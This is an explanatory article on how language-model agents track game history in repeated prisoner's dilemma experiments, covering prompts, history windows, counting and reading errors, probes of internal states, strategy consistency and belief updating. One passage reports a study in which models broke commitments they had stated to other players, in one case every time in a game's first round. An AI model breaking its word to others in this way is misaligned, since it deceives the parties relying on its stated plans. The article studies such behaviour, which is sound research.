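# How language-model agents track game history and stay consistent in long repeated games

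## What a language model remembers when it plays a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, and each can respond to what the other did before. To study large language models with these games, researchers describe the game in words, ask the model for a move, report what happened and ask again, often for ten rounds and sometimes for a hundred. They try to learn from the moves whether the model cooperates, retaliates, forgives or exploits. Each of these behaviors is a response to earlier rounds, and a model can respond only to the earlier rounds that appear in the text it receives.

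### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models play it with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In each cell below, player A's points come first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
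|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two players who each look after their own score end up with 1 point apiece, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

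Repetition changes the problem because a player can answer a defection in one round with defections in later ones. With these payoffs, steady cooperation also gives the pair their highest average score. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

How much repetition encourages cooperation depends on how the game ends. Suppose both players know that it lasts exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, neither can be punished later, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, real people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

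The alternative is a fixed chance, δ, that another round follows the current one. Players then have no known last round from which to reason backwards. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. In the prompts of *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how longer histories affect cooperation, the chance of another round is 99%. With the payoffs above, the expected total would be 300 points for cooperating and 104 for defecting.

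Some experimenters tell the model how many rounds the game will last, while others tell it only the chance of another round. Some combine the two by fixing the length without revealing it. Fontana and colleagues told their models that the game would last 100 rounds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the game lasts thirty rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another one. A player who knows the game's length needs the round number to work out how near the end is. If the chance of continuation is constant, the future looks the same after round 5 as after round 95, so the player doesn't need the round number to choose a strategy.

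### How the past gets into the prompt

Textbook accounts of repeated games assume that both players can consult the results of every previous round. A language model cannot do this by default. In each call to the model, an experimenter's program sends a text, known as the prompt, and the model sends a text back. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless, which means that the program has to send the whole conversation again each time. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless.

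Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers between rounds, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still needs the text as input, and OpenAI, for instance, bills all the earlier input in a chain of stored responses as input to each new response. The context window also limits how much text a single request can hold.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each move. The program must also pass on this reasoning for the model to see it in later rounds. Many experimental programs pass on only the moves and points, so a model that plans in round 3 to punish the other player for two rounds and then make peace won't see that plan in round 4.

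*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program puts the payoff table into sentences, adds the record (the account of past rounds) and ends with a question about the next move. It sends each player a prompt like this, written from that player's point of view. Once both have answered, the program calculates the points, adds the round to both records and sends the next prompts. The model's parameters don't change during the game, so everything it learns about its opponent comes from the record.

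After three rounds, player A's prompt might look like this. The wording is invented, but the layout is close to the one Fontana and colleagues used.

```
You are player A. You face player B again and again in the same game.
Each round you both pick Cooperate or Defect, at the same time.
  Both cooperate: 3 points each.
  Both defect: 1 point each.
  Only one defects: 5 points for the defector, 0 for the other.
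After each round, the chance of another round is 99%.
Try to earn as many points as you can over the whole game.
```

Round 1: you Cooperate, B Cooperate. You got 3, B got 3.
Round 2: you Cooperate, B Defect. You got 0, B got 5.
Round 3: you Defect, B Cooperate. You got 5, B got 0.
Totals so far: you 8, B 8.

It is now round 4. Reply with one word, Cooperate or Defect.
```

The experimenter decides almost every line of the prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the two moves with the letters B and Y and never names the game, so that the model does not simply recognise a famous puzzle. The program discarded any other reply and asked again until it received one of the two letters. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token, the small unit of text that models produce, which left no room for written reasoning before the move.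 *The Memory Curse* allows up to 500 words of reasoning. Experiments also differ in how many rounds the record includes and how it presents them.

The record of earlier rounds does not have to be true. Anthropic's guide notes that earlier turns in a conversation need not have come from the model, so an experimenter can give a model a record of three rounds that nobody played and ask it to play the fourth.

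### What each strategy needs from the record

A strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every history a player might face. Five simple strategies recur in this literature, and they differ widely in how much of the history they use. The last column applies each to the example prompt.

| Strategy | Rule | What the player must know about the past | A's move in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | Nothing | Cooperate |
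| Always defect | Defect in every round | Nothing | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | The other player's last move | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever | Whether the other player has ever defected | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first, then repeat one's own last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switch if it earned 1 or 0 | One's own last move and its result | Defect |

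Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would each have produced A's moves so far (cooperate, cooperate, defect), so nobody could tell from those three rounds which one A is playing. In round 4, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation because B cooperated in round 3. Grim trigger defects because B defected in round 2, and win-stay lose-shift defects because defecting earned 5 points in round 3. Telling those two apart takes longer. If both players defect in round 4, each gets 1 point, and win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation in round 5 while grim trigger keeps defecting for the rest of the game.

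If we delete rounds 1 and 2 and the totals from the prompt, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift work as before. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) call them memory-1 strategies, since their rules need only the previous round. Grim trigger seems to have a problem, because the prompt no longer shows the defection that triggered it.

A can still follow grim trigger from the shortened prompt if the rule refers only to the last round. The table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also writes it this way: cooperate if both players cooperated, otherwise defect. The shortened prompt shows A that it defected in round 3. A player that has always followed grim trigger defects only after the other side has defected, so A can infer that B did so at some point. But the two versions of the rule agree only if A never makes a mistake,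 which is a lot to assume of a language model. If A cooperates by mistake in round 5 and B also cooperates, A will keep cooperating under the last-round rule, while the ordinary rule still requires it to defect forever.

### Three ways for a move to go wrong

Suppose an experimenter instructs a model to play grim trigger and puts it in player A's position in round 4, where the right move is to defect. If the model answers "Cooperate", there are at least three possible explanations.

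The record may be incomplete, because many experiments use a history window that includes only a set number of the most recent rounds. If the window is one round long, B's defection is missing, and the model may have done nothing wrong with the information it had. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the window is ten rounds, so round 1 disappears from the prompt in round 12. Totals do not always supply the missing information. Fontana and colleagues print a sample prompt from round 7 of a game with a five-round window. Its "in total" lines add up to five moves for each player rather than the six already played, so a defection in round 1 would not appear in the list or the totals.

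A reading error occurs when the record is complete but the model gets a fact in it wrong, such as a past move, a total or the current round number. For example, the model might attribute B's defection in round 2 to itself, conclude that B has always cooperated, and apply grim trigger correctly to this mistaken history.

A model can also have the facts right and still make the wrong move. Its chain of thought might mention B's defection, state that grim trigger therefore requires defection, and then end with "Cooperate". This is an execution error, a move that contradicts the strategy the model stated or was told to follow. If there was no such strategy, cooperating after B's defection is not an execution error, and may be generous.

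The term "lapse" covers reading errors and execution errors, but not gaps in the record, which are the fault of whoever wrote the prompt. All three appear as the same word in the experimenter's log.

This is more than a technical nuisance because researchers mostly care about models' dispositions, not their scores. A disposition here is how a model tends to act in a given strategic situation when it has understood that situation correctly. Fontana and colleagues, for instance, use the sequence of moves to calculate how forgiving a model is, meaning how readily it cooperates again after the other player has defected. They hope such simulations can help audit whether models behave as their makers intend.

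If the example prompt assigns no strategy and A cooperates in round 4, the move is evidence of a forgiving disposition only if A had B's round 2 defection in its prompt, read it correctly and cooperated on purpose. If round 2 was missing from the record, or A misread it as mutual cooperation, A had nothing to forgive. A may also have written that it would punish B and then given the wrong word, in which case the log records cooperation that A didn't intend. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt may well fix a misreading, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a disposition.

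In a prisoner's dilemma almost any sequence of moves is plausible, so a strange sequence does not by itself reveal confusion. Asking the model to explain its move does not reliably reveal it either, because a model that has misunderstood the game can invent a reason afterwards. Fontana and colleagues therefore added comprehension questions with known answers, such as what a player did in round 5 or how many points it has collected.

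Akata and colleagues found the same ambiguity with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They matched it against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. It may have failed to register the opponent's change, or it may have registered the change and kept defecting anyway. Defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points, mutual cooperation earned 8, and the researchers had told GPT-4 that the game would last ten rounds. A selfish player that read the record correctly would therefore also have kept defecting.

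## Getting the past wrong: round numbers, moves and totals

A model playing tit-for-tat only has to look up B's last move. It has to count across many rounds to find how often B defects, and add up its points from every round to find its own score. In a game with a known end, it also needs the current round number.

How hard it is to get the totals and round number right depends on what the experimenter puts in the prompt. The example prompt for round 4 includes both, so a model can copy them. Without those lines, it would have to add 3, 0 and 5 and work out that round 4 comes after round 3. Few models would fail at that, but adding up sixty rounds is much harder.

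### The comprehension test of 2024

Fontana and colleagues checked these abilities while still developing their prompt. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models played three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated at random half the time. (The caption of the results chart gives 100 games instead of three.) In every round, the researchers asked the models three types of question.

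| Type | What they asked | What the model had to do with the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest and highest payoff, the allowed moves, the payoff for a given pair of moves | Read the rules |
| Time | The current round, a player's move in a given round, the points from that round | Copy the round number, or find one entry |
| State | How often a player chose a move, a player's total points | Copy a total |

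The questions asked at each round covered every earlier round, so at round 50 alone they covered 49 rounds. Most accuracies were between 0.8 and 1.0.

An accuracy of 0.8 is less impressive on questions that are easy to guess. The opponent chose at random between two moves, so a model that guessed its move would be right half the time. A model that found the move in 60% of cases and guessed in the other 40% would score 0.8. The averages also don't show whether the mistakes came mostly from long records.

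An earlier version of the prompt listed the rounds without any totals, so Llama 2 had to do the sums itself. It did much worse on the questions about points and how often a player had chosen each move. When the researchers added the totals, its answers became nearly perfect. That is a good reason to include the totals, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 can calculate them from the list of rounds. Its answers to the round-number question don't show that it can work out the current round either, because the final prompt included that number. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step did not improve its answers.

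All three models are now old, so their scores don't indicate how a 2026 model would perform. Later models have also shown a gap between how well they copy a total and how well they calculate one.

### Why counting is harder than looking something up

At each token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention, which gives different weights to the earlier parts of the text and draws information mainly from those with high weights. This works well for the question "What did B play in round 5?" because "round 5" also appears in the record, so the model can put most of its weight on that line and copy the move.

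No single line of the game history states how often B has defected. A model that has to answer immediately must combine all the relevant lines into one number.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count short records about city scores scattered through a long passage. They compared answers with and without written reasoning in 12 groups of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without written reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

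In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, Shan and colleagues identified the attention heads (small components that gather information from earlier text) that responded most to the records. Just before the model answered, these heads covered the equivalent of about 80% of the records, so the models did not simply overlook them. Disabling these heads in Qwen3-8B changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4% for randomly chosen heads. The researchers suggest that noise builds up as the model combines more records. They also found that the internal states for neighboring counts move closer together as the count rises, which makes nine harder to tell from ten than two from three.

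With reasoning, a model can list the records one at a time, so each step is a lookup and the list so far helps the model keep its place. Averaged over all the counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model group.

If each lookup goes wrong independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N entries correctly is about (1 − γ)^N. With a 1% error rate per lookup, that chance is 82% for 20 entries and 37% for 100. The error rate per lookup also appears to rise as the text gets longer. The reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B counted five records correctly in 96.7% of short passages but in 70% of 20,000-token passages.

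The figures don't apply directly to game records, which are denser than these passages because every line matters and 100 rounds take up only a few thousand tokens. The difference between counting with and without reasoning probably does apply, and it affects how we interpret experiments that allow no reasoning, such as those in which Akata and colleagues requested single-token answers. Even the 500 words allowed in *The Memory Curse* would leave a player going through a 100-round record only five words per round.

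### Short lists and long sums

Models can miscount even in much shorter texts. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open-weight models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. On 520 lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30.2% for OLMo 2 32B to 88.7% for Qwen 2.5 72B, with Llama 3.1 70B at 46.5%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 40.2%, even though it was trained to reason before answering.

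The models also made different mistakes. When Llama 3.1 70B miscounted a list of common words, its count was too low 99% of the time. Qwen 2.5 32B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. In one comparison, it counted ten items correctly every time but eleven items correctly only 5% of the time. If Llama also undercounted moves in a game record, which Ait Hou and colleagues did not test, it would underestimate how often B had defected and might look forgiving because of a counting error.

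Lists of random letters and digits were easier than lists of common words, even though each item took about four times as many tokens, possibly because the random strings are easier to tell apart. Entries in game records are much harder to tell apart, since they repeat "Cooperate" and "Defect" line after line.

Newer models seem to do better on plain lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also had models count list items without reasoning. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%. Accuracy stayed high for lists of up to 20 items. However, Zhang and colleagues put three solved examples before each question, while Ait Hou and colleagues gave none in their main test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer models and how much from the examples.

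Counting the rounds in a record is like counting the items in a list. Counting B's defections is harder, because the model has to count only some of the lines. A player may also need several tallies at once, such as both players' cooperations and defections. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a similar task, counting several different words in the same paragraph. The models counted a single word reliably but did considerably worse with several.

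Points add another step. With the payoffs used so far, A's total is

total = 3 × (rounds in which both cooperated) + 5 × (rounds in which only A defected) + 1 × (rounds in which both defected).

A model can work out the total from three counts or by adding the points round by round. If it misses one round of mutual cooperation, the total is 3 points too low.

A model can total a long run of identical outcomes by multiplying instead of adding. After 30 rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, A has 30 × 3 = 90 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of where models fail at algebra, includes sums of identical terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every length tested from 5 to 300 terms, which the study attributes to multiplying. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms on. Both models are small and several generations old. Multiplying helps less when players keep switching moves, because the model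 must first count each outcome.

### Early, middle and late moves

Even when a model doesn't report a past move, researchers can look for traces of that move in the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from these numbers. To find out whether the states contain B's move in round 7, researchers collect them from many games, train the probe on some of the games and test it on the rest, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

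Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games with two moves, labeled A and B. The prompt listed every past round and its result. They trained linear probes to recover the opponent's earlier moves from the model's internal state in round 15, at the last token before the model gave its move.

The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, and the probes for these moves became almost perfect after only about 20 passes through the training data. Probes for moves in the middle of the game needed the most passes to reach 80% accuracy. Ease of decoding therefore forms a U shape across rounds, much like the pattern psychologists find when people recall a list.

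The experiment measures how quickly a probe learns, not what the model answers, so it doesn't show that Llama 3.1 70B forgets the middle of the game. The middle rounds are still in the prompt. If someone asked about round 7, the model's attention could go back to that line, and its internal state before the answer would be different from the one in the experiment. A model choosing its next move may also have little use for each middle move separately, because a rough frequency is enough to judge whether B usually plays A.

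A model can also answer incorrectly when a probe can easily decode the correct answer from it. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, while it was counting list items. The probe recovered the correct count for 97.9% of the lists, but the model's answer was correct for only 46.5%. The pattern held in all seven of their models. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

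So neither a successful probe nor a slow-learning one settles whether a model can recall a move. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit the U shape by cooperating early and late and defecting in between, but the probe results alone don't show that this would work. To test it, someone would need to vary only the position of the defections and see whether the model's moves change.

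### Taking round 9 for the last round

Getting the round number wrong matters most near the end of a game whose length is known. Suppose A and B play exactly ten rounds with the usual payoffs, B plays tit-for-tat, and both have cooperated for eight rounds. A plans to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when B can no longer respond. If A mistakes round 9 for the last, it defects one round early. The table compares this with two other ways of playing the last two rounds. It assumes that A, after defecting early, defects again in the unexpected tenth round.

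| A's behavior | Round 9 (A, B) | Round 10 (A, B) | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates to the end | Cooperate, Cooperate | Cooperate, Cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Defects in the last round and counts correctly | Cooperate, Cooperate | Defect, Cooperate | 8 | 3 |
| Defects in the last round but takes round 9 for it | Defect, Cooperate | Defect, Defect | 6 | 1 |

Because of the miscount, each player scores 2 points fewer than under the same plan carried out correctly. A tends to defect in the last round and was wrong about which round that was. From the moves alone, A appears to have exploited a partner who had cooperated for eight rounds, even though future cooperation was still at stake. A game theorist might wrongly suspect that A expected B to defect in round 10 and decided to defect first.

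Fontana and colleagues' behavioral scores would not show that A had miscounted. Their "nice" score is 1 for a player who is never the first to defect and 0 otherwise, so A gets 0 whether or not it miscounts. Their "troublemaking" score measures how often a player defects after the other has cooperated. A would do that once if it counted correctly and twice if it miscounted, which would double its score.

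If the prompt doesn't include the round number, a model could get it wrong in several ways. It might confuse the number of completed rounds with the current round number, or miscount the lines. If the prompt shows only the last ten rounds of a longer game, without numbering them, counting the lines would give ten after every round from the tenth onward. Printing the current round beside the length of the game removes the need to count, though a model could still misread the numbers.

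### Frontier models

The best direct evidence of reading errors in recent frontier models comes from very short lists. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last of the letters X, V, Z and Y, with reasoning turned off, it was wrong 27% of the time. They also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on lists of 20 letters, again without reasoning. Across the models in the study, finding an item was clearly harder when counting back from the end than when counting from the start. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy was 83.9% from the start and 16.1% from the end.

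Players in repeated games often need to count back from the end. One who forgives a single defection but punishes two in a row has to know B's last two moves. If the record is a bare string of moves, the model has to find the second-to-last item, as in the letter test. If the rounds are numbered, it can look for "Round 8" instead. Frontier models are close to perfect on many tests of finding a stated fact in a very long text, according to Zhang and colleagues, who did not run those tests themselves. Finding B's move in a numbered round is much more like those tests than like the letter test.

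Such mistakes can easily go unnoticed in a game. Picking the wrong letter from a list of different letters gives a wrong answer, but a model that reads B's move from round 7 instead of round 8 is still right whenever B made the same move in both. If B has a 90% chance of cooperating in each round, independently of the others, any two rounds have an 82% chance of matching.

Reasoning helped the larger open models in this study but not the smallest ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 63% on the position questions without reasoning and 94% when it could first write up to 256 tokens of reasoning. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with the Claude and GPT models.

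Sobotka and colleagues gave the frontier models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a scratchpad for reasoning in games and asked them, among other things, how likely the opponent was to play each move. A model needs at least a rough count of the opponent's past moves to answer well. In almost all the tests, the reasoning models were much more accurate than the models that answered directly.

Neither study asked a frontier model for the current round or a particular past move in a game, and neither measured how often a model's written reasoning misstates a past move. So it would be wrong to assume that these models always read the record correctly. Errors seem least likely when the model can reason before it moves and the prompt numbers the rounds and gives the totals. Experimenters who supply a long, unnumbered record and accept only a one-word reply have much more reason to check for errors.

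## Knowing the past but not keeping to a strategy

We need an exact definition of consistency to tell when a move is an execution error. A strategy can prescribe either a definite move or a probability for each possible move. A player is consistent with a strategy of the first kind if, in every round, the player makes the move that the strategy prescribes for the history that actually occurred.

That history includes the player's own mistakes. Suppose A plays win-stay lose-shift but mistakenly defects in round 5 while B cooperates. A earns 5 points, so the rule requires A to defect again in round 6. This second defection is correct, even though a player who had made no mistake would be cooperating.

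### Four kinds of consistency

People use the word "consistent" for at least four things, depending on what they compare the move with.

| Kind | What the move should match | An inconsistent player |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instructed rule | The move that the rule prescribes after this history | The experimenter assigns grim trigger, B defects in round 2, and A cooperates in round 4 |
| Following a stated plan | What the model has just written that it will do | A writes that it will punish B, then answers "Cooperate" |
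| Keeping the same rule | The rule that fits the player's earlier moves | A copies B's last move for 20 rounds, then ignores B |
| Repeating the same move | The model's other answers to an identical prompt | A receives the round 4 prompt 20 times and cooperates in 11 of them |

A model can give repeatable answers without following its strategy. If it answers "Cooperate" every time it sees a round 4 prompt that shows an earlier defection, it is perfectly repeatable but violates grim trigger every time. Experimenters can make a model repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Sobotka and colleagues ran their open-weight models this way.

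The hardest thing to test is whether a player keeps to the same rule. Every round has a new history, so any sequence of moves fits some strategy. The test is only meaningful for a short list of simple rules, such as those that depend only on the previous round. The same situation then comes up repeatedly, and the player should respond the same way each time.

Fontana and colleagues compare a model's moves with those that well-known strategies would have made against the same opponent. A high similarity score doesn't establish that the model is following a strategy, because different strategies can produce the same moves. For example, Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger all cooperate in every round against an opponent who never defects.

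### Changes that are not mistakes

Suppose B defects in round 3 and A cooperates in round 4. B defects again in round 8, and this time A defects in round 9. Both times A had cooperated in the previous round and B had defected, so no fixed rule based on the last round alone fits A's moves. A may be forgiving the first defection and punishing every later one, or it may have changed its opinion of B, and we can't tell which from its moves. If we repeat the round 9 prompt and A defects almost every time, we can at least rule out chance.

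New information can also justify a different move after the same game history. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once early on, but when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating from round 3.

Counting how often a player switches moves is a poor measure of error, because a player following tit-for-tat perfectly will switch every round if its opponent alternates. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four repeated games. On average, they switched between adjacent rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with a one-sentence message before play. The messages made play steadier, but the drop in switching doesn't by itself show that the models made fewer errors.

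A player can also break a stated plan on purpose. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports, round by round, how often models broke their stated commitments in several games. In a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, the Claude model broke its commitment 100% of the time in the first of ten rounds and 8% in the last. The Llama model's rate stayed between 83% and 91% throughout. A rate of 100% looks more deliberate than accidental, so a broken promise to another player is weak evidence of an execution error, and a move that contradicts the model's private reasoning is much better evidence.

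When a strategy calls for randomizing, an agent that always gives the same answer to the same prompt is not following it, even though identical answers usually indicate consistency. For example, a generous version of tit-for-tat might forgive a defection with probability one third, so a player following it should sometimes cooperate and sometimes retaliate when shown the same defection.

A player that repeatedly punishes twice and then forgives once is hard to detect. It forgives a third of the time, as it should, but its opponent can predict exactly when. To notice this, we'd need to look at the order of the moves as well as their frequency.

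### When the prompt assigns the strategy

The clearest test of rule-following would tell an agent to play tit-for-tat or grim trigger against a scripted opponent, then measure how often its move in each round is correct. Such tests seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes from poker and from tasks in which the prompt specifies the probabilities the agent should follow.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), three models played poker under four prompts, one of which told them to follow a game-theory-optimal rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the rule least, or close to least, under that prompt. DeepSeek-Reasoner followed it most under that prompt, with 59.9% adherence, but the differences in its adherence across the four prompts were not statistically significant.

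Optimal poker moves are hard to calculate, so a model may play a wrong move because it failed to work out what the rule required. Tit-for-tat needs no such calculation, so these adherence rates are probably weak evidence of how well a model would follow it.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, removed the need to calculate probabilities by telling the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. There was no opponent and there were no payoffs. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each decision took place in a new conversation.

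When the two probabilities differed and the models could reason first, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini did so every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instructed probabilities exactly would have produced about 166. If the same happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a model instructed to forgive one defection in three would almost never forgive, and its behavior would be highly repeatable.

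The models seem to know the concept of mixing. Foster also had them play a one-shot game in which the best strategy is to randomize, and read a random sample of their replies. In all 48 replies sampled from Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Haiku (for Haiku, in one of the two roles), the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose an action.

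A model might randomize better if it could see its earlier choices. Foster tested this by giving models that record during sequences of ten decisions. When the target probabilities were equal, five of the six models came close to an even split, but they did it by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. When the target for the named letter was one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. Like the player who punishes twice and then forgives, Gemma was following a count rather than randomizing each choice.

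Giving the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 largely solved the problem. The tool let them turn the mixture into a fixed rule, such as "choose J if the number is below one third", which they followed very well. The average gap between the stated and actual frequencies fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. This is mildly encouraging for tit-for-tat, which also needs only one fact and a fixed response, but it doesn't show how well a model would follow tit-for-tat in round 80.

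The further training that turns a base model into an assistant may contribute to this predictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew their move probabilities and countered their most likely move. Aligned models, which have had this training, did worse than the base models they came from.

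### Opinions that stop keeping up with the evidence

Many players have no assigned rule and must work out what kind of opponent they face. Sobotka and colleagues, whose probes of past moves appeared in the previous section, also tested this step, using repeated games with random payoff tables instead of the prisoner's dilemma.

In one version, the prompt stated that the opponent was one of two types. In the sample prompt, type 1 plays action A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Suppose the model starts by thinking both types equally likely. Bayes' rule says how far each move should shift that opinion:

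- If the opponent plays A, the odds of type 2 grow by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, which raises its probability from 50% to 69%.
- If the opponent plays B, the odds change by a factor of 0.37/0.72 ≈ 0.51, which lowers its probability from 50% to 34%.

A given move multiplies the odds by the same factor in round 1 and round 15. Sobotka and colleagues took the logarithm of the odds, so each move adds or subtracts a fixed amount (here, A adds 0.81 and B subtracts 0.67). They estimated the model's actual opinion by asking the model, which gave its "verbal belief", and by training a linear probe on its internal states, which gave its "internal belief".

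They then calculated the correlation in each round, across 800 games, between the actual changes in belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. A correlation of 1 means the two line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for internal beliefs started clearly higher than for verbal beliefs, but had fallen by more than half by round 10. The correlation for verbal beliefs also fell.

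Sobotka and colleagues also measured the size of the belief changes, because a model whose beliefs always changed half as much as they should would still have a correlation of 1. Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs mostly changed in the right direction. The changes were about the right size in early rounds but too small later, as the model reacted less and less to new evidence.

Some of this decline may come from how updating was measured. In log odds, moving from 97% to 98% is about as large a change as moving from 50% to 60%. Late in a game, when the evidence often leaves little doubt about the opponent's type, a tiny error in the probe's estimate can look like a large error in updating. The opponent also never changed type, so a model that reacted too little in round 12 might already have identified the type correctly. Weak updating would do more damage against an opponent who cooperated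 for 30 rounds and then stopped, but this experiment did not include one.

Frontier models showed the same pattern, though Sobotka and colleagues could test only the beliefs these models stated. The decline was slower for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models with a scratchpad.

### Good beliefs and worse moves

A player with an accurate belief about its opponent must still use that belief to choose a move. Suppose action A scores 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B scores 3 and 5 in the same two cases. If the opponent has a 70% chance of playing A, then action A averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and action B averages 3.6, so A is the best response.

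A player who picks at random averages 4.2 points. A player who chooses A 60% of the time averages 4.32, which is only a fifth of the way from the random average to the optimal one.

Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation for 1,000 two-action games. Llama 3.1 70B covered 34.4% of the distance. Best responses to the belief that the probe decoded from the model's internal state would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a total of about 97.5%. The model therefore had the information it needed for almost optimal play but used it poorly.

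Across three open-weight models, best-responding to the decoded belief would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games. This figure makes the gap look worse than it is because it counts any gain, however small. A model that chooses the better action with 98% probability still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it. However, using only the model's most likely move did not remove the gap.

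The researchers tested whether the decoded beliefs influence the moves by shifting the model's internal state toward a different belief about the opponent. In around 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance, the model's play moved closer to what that belief would normally produce. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the moves much more but did not reliably raise the payoff.

One reason for the poor moves was a bias toward the letter A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but the probabilities it gave action B when B was best were much lower and widely spread. The bias stayed with the letter A after the researchers reversed the order of the actions. In a prisoner's dilemma that labels cooperation A, this bias could easily make a model look more cooperative than it is.

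Label bias varies by model. GPT-5.4 mini favored the label B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little of this bias when they reasoned first. When Nemotron answered without reasoning in Foster's one-shot game, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini would have received a higher payoff in only 8.5% of cases if it had played the best response to its own stated belief. In games with three actions, that share rose to 28.1%.

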